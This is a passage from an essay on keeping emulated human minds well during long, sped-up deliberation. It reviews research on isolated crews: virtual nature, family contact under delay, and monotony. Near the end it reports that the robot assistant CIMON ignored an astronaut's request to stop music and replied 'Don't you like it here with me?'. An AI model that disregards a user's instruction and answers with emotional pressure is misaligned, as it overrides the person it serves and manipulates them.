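Negative mood, on the same scale from 10 to 50, fell 2.5 points, from 16.4 at the start of the study to 13.9 after scented sessions, which was statistically significant. Without scent it fell 1.7 points, from 18.3 to 16.6. That drop was not significant, but only four people in that group gave usable answers. The two drops were similar in size, so scent may have added very little.

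It isn't clear that the headset caused even these drops. The researchers took the starting measurement only once, about four days into the voyage, rather than before each session, and the control group never filled in the questionnaire after a comparable break. A sailor who sits in the ship's medical unit for half an hour, away from the noise and the work, might well feel less irritable even without the virtual nature. Over the two weeks, changes in mood and stress did not differ between the three groups, and tests of thinking showed no consistent benefit. Equipment problems may partly explain these results, since the team had to use a less powerful laptop and some sessions had delayed pictures or missing sound. All eleven headset users who gave feedback still wanted to use it again.

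### Nature films in solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement have less contact with nature than most crews. Nadkarni, Hasbach and colleagues (2017) studied men at the Snake River prison in Oregon who spent about 23 hours a day alone in bare cells, in *Impacts of nature imagery on people in severely nature-deprived environments*. According to Scientific American, one group of 24 could choose between exercise and a room where they watched 45-minute films of forests, mountains and oceans, up to five times a week, while another group of 24 had only the exercise.

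Inmates in solitary confinement who watched nature videos were 26% less likely than the comparison group to face discipline for violence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers figure out how to calm inmates in solitary confinement* (2017). The magazine Governing reports that nearly half of the viewers said their mood stayed better for several hours, and that 80% found solitary confinement easier to bear.

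The measure of violence is valuable because it does not depend on what the prisoners thought of the films. However, it relies on staff, who presumably knew which men were watching and may have treated them differently. With groups of 24, a few violent men could also account for much of the gap. Besides the scenery, the viewers had a choice that the others did not and somewhere else to go. Showing films of city streets in the same room would have made a useful comparison.

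Critics also objected, Scientific American reports, that a prison can more easily justify continuing solitary confinement if films make it more bearable. Similarly, a pleasant forest in a virtual deliberation environment might keep an emulated person from complaining about an assignment that nobody should have given them.

### Novelty, nausea and missing comparisons

Sharp and colleagues reach a favourable overall judgement, but the 19 studies they reviewed offer limited support for it. Only six aimed mainly to change mood, and six others were about training people to handle a fire on a virtual space station. None was a randomised controlled trial, and none took place in space or had astronauts as participants. All sixteen that tested for statistical significance found at least one significant change, but a study that measures ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of finding one even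 if the intervention has no effect.

Better trials would need active controls, meaning comparison groups that receive something equally new and pleasant, because people's mood can evidently improve a little while they take part in an experiment, even without nature. *Can Simulated Nature Support Mental Health?* (Browning, Mimnaugh and colleagues, 2020) mainly compared students who spent six minutes outdoors with students who watched a film of the same place in a headset. *A systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of virtual reality nature effects* reports that negative mood also fell in that experiment's third group, which had no nature.

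Long-term use is the other large gap. Interest declined at Alert, and one participant in the earlier scent experiment found the landscape boring the second time. Abbott and colleagues warn that sailors who kept returning to the same scene may have stopped responding to it. One HI-SEAS mission had sixteen scenes available, which would last less than four months at one new scene a week.

Novelty can also make virtual nature less restorative. *Non-linear effects of technological immersion on directed attention restoration* compared nature on a phone, a tablet and a headset. The headset did not restore attention clearly better than the tablet, and there was moderate evidence that it did no better than the phone. The suggested explanation is that newcomers are so busy looking around that their attention gets no rest. If so, single-session experiments might underestimate the benefit to practised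 users. *Daily exposure to virtual nature reduces symptoms of anxiety in college students* provides some evidence that the benefit can persist with repeated use, though students can go outdoors between sessions.

Some people cannot use the method because it gives them motion sickness, probably because they see movement that their balance organs and muscles do not sense. Litleskare, MacIntyre and Calogiuri (2020), in *Enable, Reconnect and Augment*, cite rates of up to 100%, depending on the scene, the equipment and the length of the session. The effects were milder in the warship study, probably because sailors could jump from place to place without appearing to glide. They had slight nausea or dizziness in five of 45 sessions.

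Differences in preference are easier to accommodate. White, Stankovic and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 articles on sensory countermeasures in *Sensory-Based Alterations and Countermeasures in Spaceflight and Spaceflight Analogs*, and thought that personalised, multisensory ones looked particularly promising. The warship trial does not yet support this for smell. More evidence may come from a project combining scenes, sound and scent in simulated confinement, which Nyborg (2026) presented at the European Space Agency in *Reducing Sensory Deprivation and Stress in Astronauts Through Nature-Based VR*.

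### Does a known simulation restore less?

Real nature usually helps more than virtual nature. *An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) reached the conclusion in its title by combining earlier experiments. In the six-minute experiment with students, the outdoor visit and the film reduced skin conductance and negative mood about equally, but only the visit improved positive mood. *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood* compared virtual and real nature with a real city in a trial with 120 older adults. Compared with the city group, positive mood improved by 2.8 points more after virtual nature and 3.9 points more after real nature. These estimates are too uncertain to show which was better, and negative mood improved significantly only with virtual nature.

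Litleskare and colleagues conclude from the research that virtual nature seems better than no nature but worse than real nature. They expect better equipment to narrow the gap but never close it. One participant in their trials said that real nature would always be better, partly because "you know where you are".

That remark could mean that knowing a scene is artificial spoils it. These experiments can't test that, because a real forest also has fresh air, smells and sunlight that a filmed one lacks, and people can see it without a headset. To isolate the effect of knowing, researchers would have to show two groups the same thing and give them different beliefs about it, for example by telling only one group that a window was really a screen.

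Knowing that the nature is virtual clearly does not remove the whole benefit. People at the South Pole knew that the forest in their headsets was not real, and they still found it restorative. For an emulation, most of the other differences from real nature could disappear. There would be no headset, and the air could be warm and smell of pine. The deliberator would still know that the trees were virtual, but the same would be true of their kitchen and friends. People might get used to that. Someone who has pruned the same virtual apple tree for thirty years may no longer care much what it is made of, although this is a guess, because no headset user has been in that situation.

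### Living in the forest

Virtual nature gives a crew a short break from a metal room. An emulated deliberator's whole world would be virtual, so the designers could put the house in a forest. If the problem is a lack of nature, that would solve it without a countermeasure. If the sessions help mainly by interrupting tiring work, the deliberator would still need breaks, because thinking about one difficult question all day is tiring even in a forest.

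The two theories suggest different designs. If natural scenes are calming in themselves, people who live among them should continue to benefit. If the benefit comes from contrast with everyday surroundings, a deliberator who works in a virtual forest would soon associate it with work and might need to get away from it.

Some evidence suggests that the scene itself helps, not only its contrast with what people usually see. *Daily exposure to virtual nature* cites a 33% lower risk of anxiety and a 37% lower risk of depression for people in greener neighbourhoods, who see the same trees every day. Healthier or richer people may be more likely to move to such places, however. *Chronic nature exposure does not moderate affective and attentional effects*, a 2026 study of single visits to nature, found that people who already had plenty of nature in their lives gained about as much from a visit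 as people who had little. That is hard to explain if the benefit comes only from contrast, though presumably few participants had gone eight months without seeing a tree.

Isolated crews provide the best evidence that what people want from a scene seems to depend partly on what they have been without. Anderson and colleagues noted in 2017 that city scenes do not generally restore people in ordinary life, but suspected that isolated people might feel differently. Their later case studies found that city scenes did improve mood, perhaps because the viewers missed streets and crowds. At the South Pole, however, people who had been without both cities and nature still preferred nature overall.

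Both explanations are probably partly right, and designers could act on both by making nature the ordinary surroundings and also providing cities, coasts and other places to visit. A deliberator who had lived among trees for fifty years might find a crowded market more refreshing than another forest.

Crew research provides little evidence about permanent surroundings because its sessions are short. The closest evidence comes from experiments with interiors and artificial windows. Sharp and colleagues reviewed one in which forty people spent less than fifteen minutes in each of two virtual designs for crew quarters and felt calmer in the one with natural features such as wood and plants. Neilson and colleagues mention that a window display with realistic depth improved people's mood, while flat displays were less successful. Anderson and colleagues suggested a virtual window that a whole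 crew could see throughout the day. Researchers could learn much more about whether the effect lasts if a station kept one running all winter and sometimes switched it to a city scene or turned it off.

How much of the benefit would carry over also depends on what the emulation includes. Recovery of attention should need little more than a brain that tires and rests as the original did. The calming response that Ulrich described involves the heart, the sweat glands and the nerves that control them, so an emulation without a convincing virtual body might get only part of it. Scents would work only if the emulation had a working sense of smell. Motion sickness need not arise if the virtual eyes, muscles and balance organs sent consistent signals. If the signals conflicted, the deliberator would be worse off than a sailor using a headset, because it could not take the headset off.

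The scenery might also influence the deliberators' conclusions. Neilson and colleagues report that astronauts who felt awe at the sight of Earth from space came back more concerned about the environment, and that pictures of waterfalls and other impressive scenery can affect how people feel towards others. Litleskare and colleagues hope that virtual nature will make people feel closer to the natural world. Most users would welcome that, but a deliberator might have to decide how much wild nature is worth preserving, or whether the suffering of wild animals is a reason to interfere with it. A designer's forest would probably have no parasites or starving deer, so someone who had lived there for a century could easily form too favourable a view of real forests.

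## Does contact with family and home help, and could sped-up minds have it?

People on isolated stations value contact with home, and it probably helps them, although researchers have seldom measured how much. An emulated person would presumably miss their family as the original would, but staying in touch would be much harder. At a high speed-up, a daughter who answered within seconds would seem to take hours.

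### Calls, letters and recordings

Astronauts on the International Space Station can contact friends and family almost whenever they like. Dev and colleagues describe scheduled private video calls, which relatives take at home, along with email and an internet telephone that works whenever the station has the right satellite link. NASA also updates a web page for each astronaut twice a week with personal news, videos and photographs. The telephone seems to help most, as astronauts praise it repeatedly in their journals, and one wrote that it "makes me feel closer to home".

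Winter-over crews in Antarctica also have email and satellite calls. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* cites research at the McMurdo, South Pole and Belgrano II stations in which people nevertheless felt less supported during isolation or grew less satisfied with the support they had.

Crews on simulated missions usually get less contact, because researchers restrict it. In HERA, NASA's habitat for 45-day simulated missions, crew members have a weekly family call in the airlock, by voice and text only, and normally have no other contact with family or friends. For part of each mission, messages to mission control take up to five minutes each way. Of the three campaigns between 2017 and 2023, only the last also delayed family calls.

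### How contact helps and hurts

Most of the evidence that contact helps is testimony. A former NASA family support officer reported that astronauts felt more relaxed and concentrated better when they believed somebody was looking after their families.

The best measurements come from *Social support from different sources*, which followed 64 people on simulated missions of 45 to 240 days. Every ten to twenty days they rated how much support they felt on a scale from 6 to 42, and 44 of them rated different sources separately. Support from family, friends and colleagues at home averaged 33.4, nearly as high as support from crewmates, at 34.7. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that support from home then fell by about 3.4 points per hundred days, and support from crewmates by 1.4. A five-minute communication delay was associated with a further drop of about one point across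 all sources.

These declines are small, and they are in how supported people felt; their families may have been writing as much as ever. People who felt more support from their crewmates reported less stress in the evening. But the researchers did not report the same test for support from home, and support averaged across all sources was unrelated to stress, so it is unclear whether better contact with home would have made anyone less stressed.

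Whether contact with home helps may depend on what is causing the stress. Dev and colleagues cite a 1985 review that found support works best when it comes from someone connected with the problem. A fellow astronaut can sympathise about a deadline, while a spouse or close friend can say more about a child who is struggling at home. In *Connecting with the outside world*, Frederiksen (2023) repeats an earlier description of crewmates as company who "are not your people". If that is right, a friendly crew can make up for only part of what its members miss.

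Contact can also hurt, especially when it brings bad news that the crew member can do nothing about. Daniel Tani's mother died in a vehicle accident during the four months that a shuttle delay had added to his stay on the space station. One cosmonaut withdrew from his crewmates for a week after his mother died. National Geographic (2016) reports that at least two of the six people on the year-long HI-SEAS mission had a death in the family, and others missed weddings and births. Smaller problems can be wearing too. One astronaut wrote in a journal about struggling to keep things going at home from orbit, and another, who had installed a camera in the living room, found it both nice and difficult to watch the family.

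If an agency held back bad news to protect its crews, cheerful letters would no longer reassure them. Most people would probably accept some painful calls if it meant they could trust the rest.

### Fifty seconds each way

*Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment that simulated deep-space communication delays with a real crew. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, such as cleaning, moving cargo and replacing broken equipment. During four of the tasks, every voice, text and video message took an extra 50 seconds in each direction, so an answer took at least 100 seconds. After each task, the participants answered questions about their mood, their performance and how well they had understood one another.

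Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* that well-being and communication quality were significantly lower during the delayed tasks, and that participants associated the delay with stress and frustration. Comparing the same people with and without a delay avoids some of the problems of comparing two crews. But only three astronauts took part, and apart from the weekly cleaning, the delayed tasks differed from the others, so some of the frustration may have come from the work.

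The experiment did not delay family calls because mission managers and NASA's Astronaut Office had concerns about doing so. The astronauts later suggested that future studies should delay personal calls too. Nobody seems to have done this and measured the result. Karasinski and colleagues coded 52 studies for their review of delay research and found none that measured how connected crew members felt to their families.

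They also interviewed 13 people with experience of delayed communication, including five former HERA crew members. With delays like those on a Mars mission, crews resorted to email, missed hearing voices, and treasured recordings. Some people became severely lonely, though the delay also led crewmates to rely more on one another. The interviewees thought families needed to practise with the delay before a mission. The year-long HI-SEAS crew concluded that "email sucks", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Astronauts Tell All About Their One Year on “Mars”*.

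### ANSIBLE, a virtual world for families

That crew also had something better than email, a NASA-funded virtual world called *ANSIBLE* (A Network of Social Interactions for Bilateral Life Enhancement; Wu, Morie and colleagues, 2016). Crew members and their families could leave each other messages there, visit the same places and use the same virtual objects. It also contained computer-controlled characters, known as software agents.

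Because messages took twenty minutes each way, most of this contact consisted of recordings. For instance, relatives recorded a Thanksgiving meal, and the crew member could later join the scene. Inverse's *Astronauts With People Skills Will Colonize Mars* describes a crew member and a friend who logged in and waited out the delay until their virtual bodies were sitting side by side on a couch.

The six crew members spent twelve months in the dome, starting in August 2015. They used ANSIBLE in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, doing whatever they liked. The researchers compared their first five months with the first five months of an earlier crew of six, who had spent eight months in the same dome with only email and recorded voice and video messages. At least once a week, everyone rated how close they felt to their friends and family and how satisfied they were with those relationships. The researchers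 measured how much each person's ratings changed from their first.

| Average change from first answer | With ANSIBLE | Without ANSIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to friends and family | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Satisfaction with friends and family | +3.1 | −1.3 |
| Stress | +0.1 | +6.7 |

The differences in closeness and satisfaction were statistically significant, but the difference in stress was not. The two crews did not differ in how close they felt to their crewmates or how satisfied they were with them. This fits the idea that ANSIBLE specifically affected relationships with home rather than just improving people's mood. Wu and colleagues suggest that it helped because a shared virtual place provides context that messages lack.

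However, the crews answered the closeness questionnaire at different moments. The ANSIBLE crew filled it in before and after each session, and the comparison used the answers from afterwards. The earlier crew had no sessions. People might feel closer to their family just after half an hour with messages from them, so the results don't show that the ANSIBLE crew felt closer during the rest of the week.

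The comparison also involves only two crews, and one may simply have had more devoted families. From the fourth month, the ANSIBLE crew also had the virtual nature scenes and self-guided psychological programme described in the previous section. Even if ANSIBLE helped, it combined several things, so it is impossible to tell how much the software agents contributed or whether the messages alone would have done as well. Over the months, the crew found the system easier to use but gave the experience lower ratings, including for how present they felt in the virtual world.

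### Waiting for a reply at a thousand times normal speed

A sped-up emulation would face a delay even if its messages travelled instantly, because people outside need time to read, think and speak. The wait it would experience is

felt wait = outside wait × speed-up.

The last row of the table shows what happens if one deliberator slows to normal speed for an hour's visit while the others carry on as before.

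| Event outside | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reply takes ten seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| A reply takes one minute | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Calls come once a week | every 10 weeks | every 1.9 years | every 19 years | every 19,000 years |
| One deliberator visits for an hour | colleagues live 10 hours | 4.2 days | 42 days | 114 years |

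If a relative takes ten seconds to answer, a mind sped up 10 times experiences a 100-second wait, the same as in the experiment on the space station. At a speed-up of 240, the wait is forty minutes, as it was for the HI-SEAS crews. Evidence from crews with delayed communication is therefore relevant to contact at speed-ups of up to a few hundred, but at 1,000 even an instant-messaging conversation would be several times slower than one with Mars.

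The comparison with Mars also fails because a Mars delay is the same for both sides, while a speed-up makes the wait feel longer to the emulation. A daughter writing to her emulated father would get long, thoughtful answers almost immediately. If he watched her on live video at a speed-up of 1,000, a two-second smile would last 33 minutes for him. The operators could record her and play the video at a comfortable speed, but he would have to wait for her to finish. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, expected that the slowness of biological people would cut very fast emulations off from them and could make meaningful relationships impossible.

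At a speed-up of 1,000, a subjective decade lasts less than four days outside, so a deliberator would be unlikely to lose a parent or miss a wedding during it. But if his mother had a three-hour operation, he would wait 125 subjective days to hear how it went. Ordinary news would also be scarce, because a subjective year lasts less than nine hours outside. His daughter might only have slept and eaten breakfast in that time.

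### What kind of contact would be enough?

The first step in the transfer test is to identify which strain a countermeasure relieves. Calls home seem to relieve worry about the family and the feeling of missing particular people. Even a short, infrequent message that everyone is well could relieve the worry, provided it was trustworthy. Missing someone is harder to relieve, and virtual scenery or new friends would not do it.

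Designers could remove the delay by running everyone at normal speed, but a century of thought would then take a century of real time. Contact should carry over to emulations fairly easily because it works largely through language, voices, faces and shared memories. A faithful emulation should therefore respond to a letter from its daughter much as the original would. For a hug, the emulation would also need a convincing virtual body, and the daughter would have to be inside the simulation.

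Letters would take almost none of the project's time, but writing them would be demanding for the family. At a speed-up of 1,000, one letter per subjective month means one every 44 minutes, day and night. Relatives could instead write in advance. A subjective decade would need 120 letters, which is feasible at half an hour each, or sixty hours in total. The crews who treasured recordings might have welcomed such a collection. But a letter written in advance can't respond to anything the deliberator says, and by the ninth year it might seem to be addressed to someone else. To avoid misleading the deliberator, the operators would need to mark each letter with the date the relative wrote it.

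Letters also give outsiders a way to influence the deliberators. A relative might argue for a particular religion or political cause, and whoever carries the letters could read, delay or remove them. Cutting off contact would also influence the deliberators. Armstrong objected to isolated researchers partly because they would lose the surrounding culture that anchors people's moral sense. Letting the deliberators correspond with several people outside and check a record for missing letters might reduce the risk of manipulation without isolating them.

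### Slowing down for a visit

A live conversation requires the deliberator to run at about normal speed. If only one deliberator slows down to talk with his family for an hour, colleagues who keep running 1,000 times faster will live through 42 days. He would come back to finished arguments, new jokes and perhaps a quarrel that everyone else had already settled. If he did this every month of his own time, he would live through only about two-fifths as much time as they did, and would gradually become an outsider both among his colleagues and in his family.

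The whole group could slow down together. Nobody would then miss anything inside, and a colleague who had no one to call would notice only that an hour had passed. The cost would be outside time. If the group normally runs at a speed-up of 1,000 and slows to normal speed for each one-hour visit, its average speed-up is

average speed-up = hours lived per visit ÷ (1 + (hours lived per visit − 1) ÷ 1,000).

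A one-hour visit every subjective week reduces the average speed-up from 1,000 to 144. Even an infinitely fast computer could raise it only to 168, because each 168-hour week would still include a visit that takes an hour outside. The next table shows the effect over a subjective century, including how much of each day the family would spend on calls.

| One-hour visits, in subjective time | Average speed-up | Outside time for a century | Share of outside time spent on calls |
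|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 37 days | 0% |
| Once a year | 898 | 41 days | 10% |
| Once a month | 422 | 87 days | 58% |
| Once a week | 144 | 254 days | 86% |

The family's time would limit visits long before computing capacity did. One visit per subjective week would require someone to be on a call for more than twenty hours a day, for over eight months. If a daughter could spare one hour a day, her father would see her about once every 2.6 subjective years.

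This may still be worth arranging. The team from the first section has a week's lead and needs five years of thought. A daily one-hour call would give each deliberator seven calls during that week. The calls would use up 4% of the team's lead, or about eleven weeks of thinking. Seven calls in five years would be much better than none, but whether the team could spare the time would depend on how close its rivals were.

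Running the deliberators more slowly throughout would make contact much easier. At seven times normal speed, a relative who called every day would reach the deliberator once per subjective week, about as often as HERA crews spoke to their own relatives. But a century of thought would then take about fourteen years, and people who feared an imminent catastrophe would probably refuse to wait that long.

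Sandberg went further and argued that if emulated people are to have human rights, they need access to real-time interaction with others. In Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that such requirements could make some emulated lives too expensive for anyone to offer. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so making a very slow one keep up with humans might multiply its cost by a thousand. The objection is weaker for fast deliberators, who would use less computing power whenever they slowed down. Hanson also compared the idea to forbidding people to live in remote places, and a reader replied that nobody should be forced to live there but people could still choose to. For deliberators, that suggests a right to slow down that they could decline to use. They should be able to change their minds later, because someone who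 agrees to a century without visits cannot know how they will feel after forty years.

### Bringing the family inside

If relatives agreed to be emulated too, they could live at the same speed as the deliberators and talk with them without delay. The family could also eat together and, with good enough virtual bodies, touch, which is more than crews can do on a call home.

Emulating families too would take considerable but not absurd computing power. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that running an emulation twice as fast takes about twice the computing power. A spouse run at the same speed as the deliberators would therefore need about as much as another deliberator. If six deliberators each brought a partner and a child, the same computers would have to run 18 minds instead of six. Everyone would run at a third of the speed, and a subjective century would take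 about 110 days instead of 37. That is still less than half the time it would take with weekly visits from outside.

Consent is much harder. A wife might agree to the scan out of love, but her emulation would wake up far from her own parents, friends and work, with the same isolation she was meant to relieve in her husband. Adding her sister would create the same problem for the sister, and continuing this way would soon require a large simulated society. The original wife's agreement would also not be enough, because her emulation would live with the consequences. The writer George Dvorsky's proposals, which Hanson criticised, included a right to decide whether to be copied and a right not to be shut down against one's will. Emulated relatives would need something like both rights, along with a way to slow down or leave.

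A child could not give meaningful consent. If an emulation could grow up, a seven-year-old who entered at a speed-up of 1,000 would be eighteen by the time four days had passed outside. She would have spent the rest of her childhood among her father's colleagues, with few other children, to keep up his morale. That seems unacceptable unless the simulation already offered children a good life of their own.

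Relatives inside might also affect the deliberators' conclusions. If the deliberators expected the operators to shut everyone down when the work ended, those with children inside would have a strong reason never to finish. The project could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing, before anyone entered, that the relatives could go on living whatever the deliberators decided. Even then, deliberators with children inside might give more weight to the interests of emulated minds than they otherwise would, and it would be hard to tell whether they were biased or had come to understand those minds better.

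### Artificial stand-ins

Designers could avoid copying anybody by using software that imitates a relative's voice, face and manner. It could answer instantly however fast the deliberator ran, and would probably need far less computing power than an emulation. But like the language model trained on a diary, it would probably invent an answer whenever the deliberator mentioned something missing from the records.

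Crew research offers little support for this remedy. ANSIBLE included software agents, but its results don't separate their effect from that of real messages, and nobody appears to have tested an artificial spouse or child on an isolated crew. Smith, Peters and colleagues (2023) report in *Off-World Mental Health* that when an astronaut on the space station asked a robotic assistant called CIMON to stop playing music, it replied, "Don't you like it here with me?" People watching were amused, but Smith and colleagues warn that such behaviour could cause problems if a crew depended on the robot. They also worry that virtual reality could deepen loneliness by constantly reminding astronauts of what they can't have. A nearly perfect imitation of an absent wife might be a more painful reminder than a virtual forest.

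If the deliberators knew about the stand-ins, they could decide for themselves whether to use them, since some might find a familiar voice comforting and others would find the idea unbearable. The relatives being imitated should also have a say, because the software would be speaking as them. If the deliberators did not know, the comfort might last longer, but it would depend on deceiving them about the people they trusted most. Anyone who discovered the deception would have good reason to doubt the letters, the colleagues and the evidence they had been using in their work. Secret stand-ins would also let the designers steer a deliberator through the opinions of someone he loved, so they fail the fourth part of the transfer test more badly than any other remedy.

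Software could help more modestly, without impersonating anyone. A daughter might leave it her diary, her school timetable and some recordings, and her father could ask it what she was probably doing that afternoon. It could play him her own words where it had them and clearly label its guesses. If he ran 1,000 times faster than she did, her afternoon would last most of a year for him, and he could send her a real letter before it ended.

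## Do varied work, leisure and control over one's day prevent monotony?

Isolated crews fill their days with work, meals, exercise and whatever amusements they can invent. Varying these activities and giving crews control over their schedule probably makes life less monotonous, but the evidence is a few small studies and a larger number of customs that merely seem sensible. Emulated deliberators might need variety and control more than crews do, because pleasant surroundings would not make a tedious task less tedious.

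### What crews complain about

Someone may find work monotonous because there is too little of it, because it is the same every day, or because it seems pointless. These causes need different remedies. Extra tasks might help someone with too little to do, but would only annoy someone who already thinks the work is useless.

Few crews seem to have too little work. *Crew emerges from Mars habitat simulation after yearlong test* (Whitt, 2026) reports that four volunteers who had just spent a year in a NASA habitat said they had little personal time. In the best-known story of a crew rebelling, the last crew of Skylab, an American space station of the 1970s, cut off contact with the ground for 24 hours because mission control was pushing them too hard. *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?* (Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues, 2018) repeats this story, but astronauts from that crew have disputed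 that the strike happened.

Repetition is a more common complaint. Goemaere and colleagues point out that astronauts spend much of their day on cleaning and maintenance, which are dull anywhere and may become duller in confinement. On a longer voyage, having too little to do might also become a problem. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports that the crew of a simulated flight to Mars slept an average of 7.4 hours a day, and slept longer as the mission went on. They may have been resting well, or may have had less reason to stay awake.

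Complaints that the work is pointless are harder to find. Dev and colleagues list meaningful work among the influences on astronauts' mental health and note that it can do harm as well as good. But most astronauts have competed for years to do their job, and the people who keep an Antarctic station's generators running in midwinter can easily see why their work is needed.

Questionnaires about stress may also miss monotony. *Affective health and countermeasures in long-duration space exploration* (Gatti, Palumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes four volunteers who lived in sealed modules for 180 days. Their scores for fatigue and for conflict and pressure tended to rise, although their overall stress stayed level and their negative emotions weakened. Four people provide only weak evidence, but a crew could plausibly tire of its daily life without becoming more stressed.

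### A year in NASA's Mars habitat

The volunteers Whitt describes took part in CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog), NASA's simulation of a year on Mars. Each crew of four lives for 378 days in a 3D-printed habitat of about 160 square metres, inside a hangar in Houston. Each member has a private bedroom, according to *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* (Kluger, 2026). The first crew came out in July 2024 and the second on 31 October 2026, and NASA plans a third mission.

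The work was fairly varied. According to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026), the second crew went on simulated Mars walks, steered a drone and a rover by remote control, grew crops and tested whether seeds would germinate in imitation Martian soil. The crew also did plenty of housekeeping. The flight engineer, James Spicer, compared the year to life on a submarine, with the crew tracking supplies down to the dish soap. Ross Brockwell, a member of the first crew, told Scripps News that daily tasks included maintenance, cooking, exercise and biological tests.

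A full timetable did not make the surroundings more varied. The second crew had no windows and heard no sounds from outside (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). They told NASA that the habitat was unusually quiet.

NASA's *Voyagers of Mars* describes how the first crew amused themselves. They celebrated holidays and birthdays and cut each other's hair. Brockwell developed a bracket so that they could safely put up a miniature basketball hoop, and designing the bracket may have been as much fun as the basketball. The medical officer, Nathan Jones, discovered that he could draw. These activities plausibly helped, but the accounts are anecdotes from people who finished the mission and were talking to the agency that ran it.

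NASA appears to have published no measurements of boredom from either mission. Jspace News reports that NASA's article on the end of the second mission gave no date for the results. Even complete results might not show which parts of the routine helped, unless NASA changed the routine during a mission and compared the weeks before and after.

### Letting the crew plan its own work

*High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) reports a study of six men in a mock spacecraft in Moscow and 18 people who monitored them from outside. For the first ten weeks, mission control wrote the work schedule and talked to the crew without delay. For the last five weeks, the crew planned and revised its own schedule. Both groups answered weekly questionnaires about their mood, their work and how they got on with one another.

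The crew reported better moods and more self-direction when they planned their own work. They met the mission's goals, and their performance was about the same overall. Mission control staff became more anxious and more confused about their role.

A Mars-like communication delay began at the same time as the new schedule, so the crew might have been happier because they controlled their work or because their supervisors could no longer interrupt them. These were also the last five weeks, and the thought of going home might have cheered them up. A better experiment would keep the delay constant and switch control between the crew and their supervisors several times.

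After the change, the four Russians' performance scores rose, while those of the two Europeans fell. The Europeans also reported a greater rise in low mood, and the Russians a greater rise in work pressure. Six men are too few to support conclusions about nationalities, but more control evidently had drawbacks for some of them that the averages did not show.

An earlier paper, *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* (Kanas, Saylor and colleagues, 2010), reported better moods and more creativity during self-planned periods in three settings: an undersea habitat, a research camp in the Canadian Arctic and the Moscow simulation. Because both papers cover the Moscow simulation, they partly describe the same men. In a summary of this research, *Increased Crewmember Autonomy during Long-duration Space Missions*, Kanas (2011) concluded that high autonomy was generally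 safe and feasible, and called for larger studies. His conclusion is reasonable, but these studies provide stronger evidence that crews can manage their own work than that doing so prevents monotony.

Planning one's own day may not be essential. Goemaere and colleagues distinguish independence (deciding without guidance) from autonomy (feeling that one acts willingly). An astronaut who follows an instruction because she agrees with the reason for it is dependent but autonomous. The researchers questioned the six members of the first HI-SEAS crew every week for eight weeks in 2013. In weeks when crew members felt more autonomous, they accepted instructions more readily and worked better with people outside the habitat. They also felt more autonomous in weeks when those people seemed more supportive, for instance by offering choices or explaining a request.

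Cause and effect could run either way, because a good week may make someone both feel freer and find instructions less irritating. HI-SEAS crews usually arrange their own schedules around assigned research and maintenance (Heinicke, Dunn and colleagues, 2017, *Evolution of Crew Work Routines in Autonomous, Long-Duration Mars Simulation Missions*). It is hard to know how much that freedom helps without comparing them with a similar crew whose whole day someone else planned.

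### Food, plants and exercise

Researchers have measured repetition better in food than in work. In *Food acceptability and selection by astronauts on International Space Station missions* (2025), 15 astronauts on stays of about six months to a year rated everything they ate at one meal a week on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings did not fall as they ate the same foods repeatedly, although the researchers had expected them to.

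The astronauts could have grown bored with the food without giving it lower ratings, because they rated only what they chose to eat and tended to settle on their favourites early. A dish that somebody had grown sick of would usually disappear from the data instead of receiving a low score. Nine of the 15 made comments suggesting that they were tiring of the menu, generally starting between one and four months into the mission. One called it "a gut punch" to open a new food container and find the same contents as in the last.

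Choice may matter as much as variety. The astronauts rated 434 different foods, and more than half had only one rater each. One astronaut complained of running short of foods he or she liked because a crewmate on a special diet was using them up. Because of menu fatigue, the American armed forces let soldiers live on packaged field rations alone for no more than 21 days. Soldiers who eat nothing else for longer tend to eat too little and lose weight.

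Growing food gives a crew something to do as well as something to eat. Landon, Begerowski and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Benefits of the ISS Pick-and-Eat Crop Growth System*, collected 106 monthly reports from 27 astronauts who had worked with plants on the space station. The astronauts most enjoyed eating the harvest and looking at the plants in their own time, and found tending them moderately enjoyable. They rated the work as more engaging and meaningful as the months passed, which would be surprising for an ordinary chore. However, only people who had taken part in an activity rated it, so the later ratings would also rise if astronauts who disliked gardening gave it up, even if nobody had come to like it more.

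There is hardly any evidence beyond custom that shared meals and celebrations prevent monotony. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine* mentions the social value of meals, but nobody seems to have compared crews that eat together with crews that don't. Pagnini and colleagues still consider it an open question whether varied food and entertainment help people cope on long missions. It is difficult to test whether exercise prevents boredom, because astronauts' muscles waste in weightlessness without it and no agency would stop a crew from exercising for a study.

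### What a deliberator would still need

Designers could prevent some of these problems. A virtual kitchen could stock every ingredient, and one crewmate's diet would not deprive anyone else. Abolishing hunger would probably be a mistake, even though it could save everyone an hour or two a day. Dinner gives people a reason to stop work and sit down together, and an emulation that remembered enjoying it would presumably miss it. Plants might matter less than on a space station, where they are among the few other living things, but tending them would still be slow work with a visible result. Exercise would not be needed to protect virtual muscles, but it could still break up a day of sitting and thinking.

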